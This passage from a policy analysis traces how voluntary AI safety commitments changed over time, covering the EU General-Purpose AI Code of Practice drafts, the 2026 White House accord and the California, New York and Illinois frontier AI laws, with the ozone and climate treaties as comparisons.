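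Crowell & Moring also note that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, so the second layer probably requires little new from them. They are more likely to have to make changes for the auditor and the board committee.

Trump's "super intelligence" accord covers fewer companies than the earlier sets of commitments. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that a breach has no legal consequences.

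The deadlines that the White House task force and the companies agreed on in December are not equally firm. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reproduces parts of the White House statement, in which the companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But they only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. This softer wording is the first of the six edits from the opening section, and it applies to the body that is supposed to receive the auditors' reports.

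### Can outsiders judge companies by these promises?

The best defence of voluntary commitments is that they made companies write down what they would do, which lets critics hold them to it. This defence holds even if companies don't keep every commitment. A scorecard such as Wang and colleagues' needs a list of promises, and METR could compare twelve frameworks because twelve companies had published them. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Critics could object to Anthropic's change in February 2026 because the old pledge was public.

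The timing of the frameworks supports this defence. Several companies had begun publishing them in September 2023, before Seoul, and would presumably have had them anyway. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no such document until they published theirs within days of the February 2025 deadline. Promising a specific document by a set date seems to have worked on them, even though nobody could punish them for missing the deadline.

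There is also some evidence that scoring companies has effects. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the Corporate Accountability Index, which has rated telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. The study drew on internal documents from the organisation that runs the index and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. It found that the ratings produced clear and newsworthy information that helped social movements. This is evidence that campaigners can use a scorecard, but not that scorecards make companies behave better.

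One weakness of this defence is that publicity punishes the wrong companies. Anthropic drew criticism for weakening a pledge that most developers never made, while Zhipu and Mistral had no framework to weaken. Companies that see this may conclude that it is safest to publish as few commitments as possible, or to keep them vague. The low scores for weight security may partly reflect the same caution.

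Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that would take little effort. About six months after signing, each company would publish what it did about each commitment and make clear what it would not have done otherwise. That would help show how much the promises changed, which their own study couldn't determine. The Seoul commitments come nearest to this, since companies must be publicly transparent about how they carry them out, subject to the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. The 2026 accord is further from it. The signatories say its four layers give the public confidence, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and no layer requires the findings to be published.

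## What happens to strict requirements when a code is written by consensus?

No law backed the summit texts or the company pledges. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it explains how to follow the EU's AI Act of 2024, which companies must obey whether or not they sign the Code. The Code's drafters also published their drafts, so we can trace a requirement from one version to the next.

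### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models "with systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act sets the threshold for this group at 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

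Each of these duties takes up only a few lines of the Act. For example, Article 55 requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The legislators left such details to codes of practice. Under Article 56, if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. Companies that don't sign may face "heightened scrutiny", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act.

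### Thirteen drafters, a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, first planned to develop the Code in private. It opened the process after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the Washington think tank CSIS. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary in September 2024, more than two thirds of them individual experts and academics.

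Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. One was Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report. They received 427 submissions before they started writing, then 354 on the November 2024 draft and 336 on the December draft. They also held workshops for model providers and met representatives of member states and the European Parliament.

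The process was only loosely one of consensus, because no participant had a vote or a veto, but the drafters still had reasons to seek agreement. In its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the European Commission told participants that the final Code "should reflect the different submissions as far as possible". The drafters also needed companies to sign the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, to accept it as adequate.

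The drafters openly gave up the key performance indicators, which would show whether a company had carried out a measure. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), finished in December 2024, included these indicators alongside commitments and measures, and the drafters wrote that they expected to include more detailed ones in the final version. Three months later, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told readers not to expect any and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. Article 56 of the Act asks for such indicators only "as appropriate", so the law did not prevent this change.

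The number of commitments for the most powerful models also fell, from 19 in December to 16 in March and 10 in July. Most of the drop came from merging commitments, so the count is a poor measure of how strict the code is. The wording of individual requirements is more informative.

| Requirement | Earlier wording | Final wording, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | "Sufficient independent expert testing" (November); outside risk assessments unless the model is "sufficiently safe" (March) | Outside model evaluations, with two defined exemptions | Clearer and harder to avoid, but narrower |
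| Risks that everyone must assess | Six types (November) | Four types | Clearer, but weaker on discrimination |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" (the Act, and the March commitment) | The same phrase, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Clearer and stronger than the Act |

### Outside testing, with two exemptions

The November draft of the code required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The draft named the AI Office as one possible tester. The word "sufficient" made the requirement weak, because a company could decide for itself that a little testing was enough.

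In March the drafters replaced the December draft's provision with a commitment to obtain independent outside assessments before release, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change because it made it harder for providers to exempt themselves.

Some technology associations objected to "burdensome" outside assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. Companies argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that there are few qualified assessors, and that the science is young. The last point is fair. Scholefield and colleagues call evaluation an immature science and quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

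The think tank interface proposed a possible remedy for the shortage of assessors. Its *Position Statement* recommended that the Code require outside assessment by default and exempt a company only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

The final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), similarly exempts a company from appointing qualified evaluators if it fails to appoint any despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then go ahead without them, but it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

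The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A small, cheap version of an existing model would probably qualify, while a new flagship would not, because it would score higher. But the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It is unclear whether a company could use this allowance to advance in small steps, comparing each model only with the one before. It would have to justify each comparison to the AI Office, which would make this harder.

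Under the final text, evaluators must also be financially and operationally independent of the company, and they should get the model version with the fewest safeguards. The text sets twenty business days as an adequate period for most tests. The White House accord of September 2026 has no such standards for its auditors.

The requirement lost some of its scope. The March draft required outsiders to assess "systemic risk", with model evaluations as one part. Under the final text, they only evaluate the model. The company alone decides whether the overall risk is acceptable, and it can overrule the evaluators as long as it tells the AI Office whether and how their findings informed its decision.

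### Six risks become four

The law firm Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* lists six types of systemic risk from the November draft: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four of these, and no longer lists the automation of AI research or discrimination as separate items.

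Automated research has mostly moved under the heading of loss of control, whose description includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. The ability to automate AI research is also on a list of capabilities that companies must consider.

The Code's requirements on discrimination were weakened more. For the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers of danger based on what the model can do. For everything else, it compiles its own list of possible risks and decides which are systemic. It must draw on examples that include privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and child sexual abuse material. But a company that considers discrimination and concludes that it is not a systemic risk of its model has done what the Code requires.

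The digital rights group CDT had already complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the March draft made the assessment of privacy risks optional and left out environmental risks. The environment did return in the final text as an example.

It is hard to tell whether this was dilution, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also sort job applications unfairly, so bias is arguably not specific to advanced ones. CDT thought this reading too narrow, since the Act itself refers to international work that counts bias and privacy among the risks. If the drafters believed the law left them no choice, they did not weaken the list to please anyone. Their closing statement, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions both "difficult trade-offs"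 and "challenging legal constraints", so either explanation is possible.

In the EU Code, loss of control stayed on the compulsory list, and the camp concerned with present harms lost ground. The reverse happened at the Paris and New Delhi summits.

### A deadline for incident reports

The Act already required companies to report serious incidents, so the drafters only had to settle how and when. The final Code has a deadline for each kind of incident, which runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

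- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A company that learns on a Monday that its model helped to shut down a power grid must report this by Wednesday, "save in exceptional circumstances". A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

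The March commitment also required companies to inform national authorities "as appropriate", which the drafters changed to "as applicable" in the final version in July. This seems to make the requirement depend more on which rules apply and less on the company's judgement.

The reporting deadlines cover only incidents that have happened. Companies don't have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. When they report an incident, though, they must mention any patterns of near misses that seem connected to it.

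### Other losses, and one gain

Protection for whistleblowers also became weaker after March. The March draft included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is the last of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", and the examples aren't binding. The EU's whistleblower directive still applies, as the drafters point out, but the Code adds little to it.

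The drafters also dropped a fixed security standard. The March version required companies to protect their unreleased model weights to at least "SL3", a level defined by the research organisation RAND, and to aim higher. The July version lets each company define its own security goal, but the goal must cover certain attackers. The Code describes one kind as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation.

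But the rule on when a company may proceed with a model became firmer. Under the March commitment, a company would compare a model's risks with its own criteria "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. Under the final text, it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This is close to what companies promised in Seoul, and the company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but it must now add a safety margin and explain its criteria to the AI Office in an unredacted document.

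### Who complained and who signed

Civil society groups and industry bodies both criticised the March draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute found its safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft", though it liked the change to outside assessment. CAIDP, an advocacy group that took part in three of the working groups, warned that the requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Some industry bodies said that "serious issues remain". The US government also objected, in a letter its mission to the EU sent in April 2025, according to press reports at the time.

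Complaints from both sides don't prove that a text is balanced, but some less partisan readers thought the drafts were improving. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that the drafters were reducing "both overreach and under-reach" in the December version (Brundage, *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The open-model company Hugging Face saw "substantial work going in a positive direction" in the March rules for the most powerful models (Hugging Face, *EU AI Act*).

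The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It later listed 21 companies and organisations as signatories to all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The list includes no major Chinese developer.

Mistral had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments when METR counted the published frameworks in December 2025. Under the Code, if any of Mistral's models is powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter, the company must submit one to the AI Office.

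Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The refusal is some evidence that the Code has substance, since no company of Meta's size refused the New Delhi commitments on principle. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it has to prove its compliance in some other way.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Because the Code has separate chapters, the drafters could keep xAI in the safety chapter without weakening the copyright chapter for everybody else. This is the kind of flexibility that removed the trade-off in Gilligan's model of treaties.

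### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

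The prospect of enforcement seems to have prompted some disclosure. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained how its practices match the Code, two days before the enforcement powers took effect. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered outside evaluations among other things (*The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Mondaq, 2026).

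Officials have also begun to settle what the Code's open phrases mean. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) describes the July 2026 session of a joint taskforce of the AI Office and the signatories. At that session, the AI Office took the view that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such clauses let a developer discount dangers that rivals' models already pose, which was one of the gaps in the Seoul commitments. The AI Office narrowed this gap without asking the signatories to negotiate a new text.

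The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal study of another loose passage, the commitment to define "clear responsibilities" for risk inside the company. It interprets the passage with the usual methods of EU law, including the principle that a rule should be read so that it has its intended effect, and ends with a detailed checklist. The study is only advisory, but a company that ignores the checklist will probably have to explain why.

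Enforcement may also restore some of what the drafting removed. In August the Commission listed the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including threats to fundamental rights as well as the Code's four compulsory risks. It also introduced a tool for whistleblowers to report breaches in confidence, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The tool makes the loss of companies' promise not to retaliate matter less, though it does not replace that promise.

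### Two agreements without such a law

The G7 countries adopted the Hiroshima Code of Conduct in October 2023, in the same week as the Bletchley summit. It is a voluntary list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. These include having models tested before release, partly by outside testers, and monitoring for incidents afterwards. The code sets no thresholds or deadlines, and each government may implement it in its own way.

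In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting scheme. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the Hiroshima Code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The scheme helps outsiders compare companies and goes further than the New Delhi commitments. But nobody checks the answers, and companies can choose not to take part.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is a binding treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". Press reports during the negotiations described the United States as the main opponent of covering private companies. If those reports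 were right, the choice left to states is a clear case of dilution in a binding treaty.

| | Hiroshima Code | Council of Europe convention | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary | Binding on states that ratify it | Voluntary, under a binding law |
| Effect on companies | Only by choice | Depends on each state | The Act binds them whether or not they sign |
| Who checks | Nobody; the OECD publishes companies' answers | States report to each other | The AI Office, which can impose fines |
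| Cost of staying out | Almost none | Almost none | Closer scrutiny, and another way to prove compliance |

Scholefield and colleagues list the Hiroshima process and the convention among the efforts that many researchers find insufficient because so many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

### Does a law protect a code from dilution?

The argument that it does applies Hovi and Sprinz's point about failed negotiations to companies: what matters is what happens to one that refuses.

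Suppose a company will sign a code only if following it is less of a burden than staying outside. With no law behind the code, staying outside brings a little bad press, say a burden of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the company accepts only a code with a burden below 2. With a law, a company that stays outside must still test its models and report incidents, and must also work out its own way of proving that it has done enough. If it puts the total burden at 6, it will sign a code with a burden of 5. If it later comes to believe that there is only an even chance of enforcement, the burden of staying outside falls to about 3, and it will hold out for a weaker code.

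A law behind a code seems to protect mainly the measures that the law clearly requires. The drafting history of the EU Code fits this pattern fairly well. Incident reporting, which the Act plainly requires, ended up with exact deadlines. The drafters dropped performance indicators, which the Act makes optional, and reduced non-retaliation, which belongs to a different law, to an example. They also took discrimination, which fits the Act's definition of systemic risk badly, off the compulsory list.

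Outside testing is the exception. The Act allows internal testing and industry lobbied against a duty to use outsiders, yet the duty became harder to avoid. The more likely explanation is that independent experts wrote the text. They decided how to handle each objection, and could adopt a suggestion such as interface's four-week search instead of dropping the requirement. A summit host who wants signatures has less reason to do that. The EU Code had both a law behind it and independent drafters, so we can't determine from this case alone how much each contributed.

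Vague words also work differently in a code backed by law. The final Code, like the summit texts, uses "appropriate" repeatedly, but its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can be wrong about whether a measure meets that definition, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to tell the company when it is.

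The convention is binding, yet its drafters still let states decide how to treat most companies, which makes it the best counterexample to a simple version of the argument. Governments were negotiating the duty itself, and those that disliked it could stay out. The EU, by contrast, had adopted its duties before anyone started to draft the Code, under rules that gave no single member state a veto, so companies could argue about details but not about whether they had any duties. A law probably protects a code only if it is in place before the code is drafted and also binds those who refuse to sign.

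Legislators can still change the law. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, but a company that expects them to be delayed too has less reason to accept a demanding code or to closely follow one it has signed.

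## Can a weak agreement grow into a strong one?

The EU passed a binding law first and then worked out a code under it. Defenders of weak agreements usually hope for the opposite order, in which governments or companies accept something easy now and strengthen it later. This can happen in four ways.

- Governments agree on a general convention and later add binding protocols.
- They found an institution that keeps working after interest in the original text has faded.
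- Companies take up a practice voluntarily, and legislators then write it into law.
- A promise leaves a written record, which critics, auditors or courts can use to judge those who made it.

### Ozone: from "appropriate measures" to a phase-out

In the early 1980s, scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on most CFC spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained neither measure. Its parties promised to take "appropriate measures", do research and share information. Judging by its wording, a reader in 1985 could reasonably have called the convention diluted.

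But the governments also passed a resolution in Vienna that asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks on CFCs and to call a conference on a binding protocol, if possible in 1987. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which its parties then tightened repeatedly.

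| Date | Agreement | Duty on richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | "Appropriate measures", no targets |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve CFC use by 1999 |
| June 1990 | London changes | End CFC use by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End CFC use by 1996 |
| October 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cut HFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, by 85% by 2036 |

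Every member of the UN has joined, and the parties have phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol covers.

The Vienna Convention took effect in September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol in Montreal, so its legal force can't explain this success. The Vienna conference helped in a more practical way, by giving an existing organisation the job of convening the next round of talks and a date to aim for. Ministers in Seoul also set a target date for proposals on AI risk thresholds, but they left the work to the host of the next summit, France, which let it lapse.

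The Montreal drafters made later tightening easier. Experts must review the science at least every four years. A two-thirds majority can bring forward the deadline for a substance that the protocol already covers, and the decision also binds countries that voted against it. The parties normally reach consensus, but a reluctant government negotiates knowing that it could lose a vote. Countries that stayed out also faced a ban on selling CFCs to the parties. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, with up to $240 million for its first three years.

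### Climate: the same design, much slower

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, study framework conventions, treaties in which governments first accept vague duties and later spell them out in protocols. These treaties usually set aims and broad duties, and create bodies to keep the process going, such as a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. The 1992 UN climate convention has all of these, but the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. The two main protocols to the convention on biological diversity took effect ten and twenty-one years after that convention did.

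The Kyoto Protocol required richer countries to cut emissions to about 5% below their 1990 level on average between 2008 and 2012, and set no limits for developing countries. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes the delay in cutting emissions at least partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties.

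The cost of acting probably explains most of the difference between the climate and ozone agreements. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas fossil fuels power whole economies. The parties to the climate convention also never agreed on voting rules, so they work by consensus, which gives reluctant governments the power that Underdal described. The climate treaties have no counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders.

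Villalobos and Maas still favour a framework convention for AI, with changes to the usual design. Governments would accept exact duties at once wherever they already agree, and vaguer duties elsewhere. The exact duties might include bans on certain kinds of AI. The convention would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, possibly with deadlines. Such a convention would be much stronger than the Council of Europe's, which they criticise for its exceptions and for duties that mostly repeat existing law.

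They acknowledge the risks. Some governments may treat the minimum duties as all that anyone expects of them. The need for a vague convention suggests a political stalemate, which would also make the protocols hard to negotiate. Time may be the largest problem. Even in the ozone case, two and a half years passed between the convention and the protocol, slightly longer than the time between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits.

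### Institutes without powers

The AI summits have never had their own secretariat, but several governments created AI safety institutes that kept working between summits. In 2024, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* called these institutes the most concrete outcome of the process up to then.

The institutes' funding and staffing varied widely. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million, and it had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025. Congress gave the American institute, part of the government's standards agency, up to $10 million in 2024.

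After a slow start following Bletchley, the vague promise of access to models became routine, at least with two companies. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

It was still voluntary. Brookings noted that the institutes were not regulators, and that their network would need to agree on risk thresholds and testing standards to improve safety. Governments dropped the work on thresholds a few months later.

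Both bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, so the change was worst for people concerned with present harms.

The American body's job changed more. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task that has little to do with whether a model is safe. It continued to test models, however. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described continuing work with the British and American bodies, which had included searching for weaknesses in the companies'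 safeguards.

The institutions therefore survived a change of government in both countries and a summit where there was little interest in them. They probably lasted because they had staff, budgets and relationships with companies, and because ministers could rename them and change some of their purposes without closing them. If the British institute had existed only as a paragraph in a declaration, the Paris summit could have ended it.

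### A scientific report with a schedule

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. About thirty countries, along with international bodies including the EU and the UN, nominated its advisers. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The full report followed in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

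Brookings compared the interim report with the work of the UN's climate panel, and warned that AI changes too fast for a process designed for climate science. Two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 partly addressed this concern. The report places no duties on anyone, and the Paris and New Delhi declarations contain little of its content. But when a government leaves severe risks out of a declaration just after an expert panel has described them, the omission is easier to criticise.

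### From company frameworks to California law

The clearest growth has happened in American states. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first American law written specifically for frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, in which legislators found that the main developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The law has therefore made the practice compulsory since January 2026.

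SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework covering ten topics. Most of these are familiar from the earlier promises. The company must describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights.

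The legislators added several things that the voluntary texts lacked:

- A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.
- It may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers or breaches of the law.
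- It faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework.

Under the last rule, a company's own promises become a standard that the state's attorney general can enforce. But companies choose what to promise. SB 53 doesn't include the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain. If a company writes that promise into its framework, the state can punish the company for breaking it. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

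Companies can avoid even this by keeping two documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary document and so was probably never enforceable in California.

### What New York gave up and Illinois added

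New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with the sponsors when President Trump had already issued an order aimed at limiting state AI laws. She signed the final version in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

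| | New York, as first passed | California, SB 53 | New York, final | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is "unreasonable" | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | None, but companies had to keep test records that others could repeat | Company reports how far it used outsiders | Same as California | Yearly independent audit |
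| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Replaced | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

The original version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training and evaluation. A court could have decided that a company had misjudged the risk, which no court can do if the company sets its own threshold.

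The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such rule. It repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word and adopts California's ten topics and narrower definition of an incident. The original bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a theft of model weights clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final law, and under the California and Illinois laws, a theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

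New York added to the California text by shortening the deadline for reporting incidents and creating a rule-making oversight office within its financial regulator. Large developers pay the office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, though the statement only covers facts such as owners and contact details. A company that doesn't want to report on internal use every three months can set its own schedule in California, but in New York the office must agree to it.

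The New York law is stronger than California's but much weaker than the bill New York's legislators had passed. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the largest fine for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum is at least 3%.

Illinois copied the same template and added the independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

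The duty to publish makes this stricter than the White House accord of September 2026, but under both, the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also wrongly credits Illinois with introducing the duty to run an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee. California's statute already contains that duty. The firm's claim that the three laws together amount to a national standard is more convincing, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state.

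The Illinois bill passed with near-unanimous support, and it is stronger than either of the laws it was modeled on. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with sponsors from both parties. Senators amended the bill before those votes. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that some of the changes addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could audit, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. The amendments also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, but they kept the duty to hire an auditor.

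### Would they have come anyway?

It is tempting to credit weak agreements with everything that came after them, but several of these bodies and laws had other origins.

The Bletchley Declaration did little to bring about the British institute. The same ministers wanted both, and the government had already funded the taskforce and announced the institute before the summit. The summit probably mattered more for countries such as South Korea and Canada, which set up institutes after it. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU issued a statement of intent on cooperation between the institutes. The strongest case for the summit's influence is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. It is hard to see who else would have gathered experts from thirty countries on that timetable.

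The state laws came only partly from the promises companies made in Seoul. Several leading developers had frameworks before then, and California's legislators were already considering a stricter bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it the next month. According to Brookings, he objected that it applied only to certain models. SB 53 also applies only to the most powerful models, so this can hardly have been his only reason.

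The Seoul commitments therefore didn't give California the idea of regulating frontier developers, but they probably made it easier to accept. A law is much easier to support when most of the companies it affects already do what it requires. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted more companies to publish frameworks, so by the time California's legislators settled the text of SB 53 in September 2025, they could fairly describe such frameworks as common practice.

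Advocacy groups also contributed much to these laws. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources of SB 53. The Secure AI Project's concerns also helped shape the Illinois amendments. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois then used it as a model for their own laws.

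The audit requirement came from an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which required a yearly report from an outside auditor. None of the summit declarations had included one. By the time six companies accepted an outside auditor in the White House accord, Illinois law already required most of them to hire one from 2028. Here the binding requirement came before the voluntary promise and may have made it easier to give.

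### When growth happened

| Weak beginning | Who carried it on | Could one objector stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | UN Environment Programme | No | Binding phase-out |
| UN climate convention | Secretariat and yearly conference | Often, in practice | Targets for some, then targets that each country chooses |
| Bletchley promise of testing | British and American institutes | Each company could refuse access | Tests, but no power to stop a release |
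| Seoul plan for thresholds | The next host | Yes | No agreed proposals |
| Companies' safety frameworks | State legislators and advocates | Only a governor, by veto | Binding laws without a stop rule |

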